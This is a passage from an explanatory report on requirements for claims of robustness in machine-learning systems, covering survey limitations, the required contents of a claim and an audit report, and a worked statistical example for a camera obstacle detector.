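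The survey is limited evidence that the requirements work. Although all the respondents had some relevant experience, 57% were aged 18 to 24, and 40% had less than a year of experience assessing robustness. Only a third had taken part in a robustness audit or assessment. It is also easy to agree that data should be accurate or that reports should mention limitations. Nobody has tested whether audits that follow the requirements find more faults.

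The content of the requirements is still sensible, since it would prevent many of the mistakes in published evaluations. A claim of robustness should state:

- which version of which model or system it covers, and where the boundary of that system lies;
- what counts as acceptable behaviour, with an acceptance criterion;
- which changes or attacks it covers, and how severe they are;
- the intended use and operating conditions;
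- the assumptions behind the claim, and everything it excludes.

The audit report should also include the evidence, the test settings, any unresolved problems and restrictions on what the auditor could inspect. It should compare other important properties, such as accuracy and privacy, before and after any measure to improve robustness. If the model, the data or the conditions of use change, the conclusions that the change may affect should be reassessed.

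For the camera, such a claim might read: "Version 3 of the obstacle detector misses an obstacle within 50 metres on fewer than one demand in 1,000, with 95% confidence, on roads where 90% of demands occur in clear weather, 9% in rain and 1% in glare. The evidence is a test with four failures in 12,000 independent demands chosen at random from this profile. The claim excludes snow, a damaged lens and deliberate attacks."

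Someone else can check this claim. With four failures in 12,000 demands, the 95% upper limit on the probability of failure per demand is about 0.00076, which is below the required 0.001. A buyer in a snowy region can see that the claim doesn't cover their roads. Attacks need a separate claim with its own threat model, perturbation budget and pass mark.
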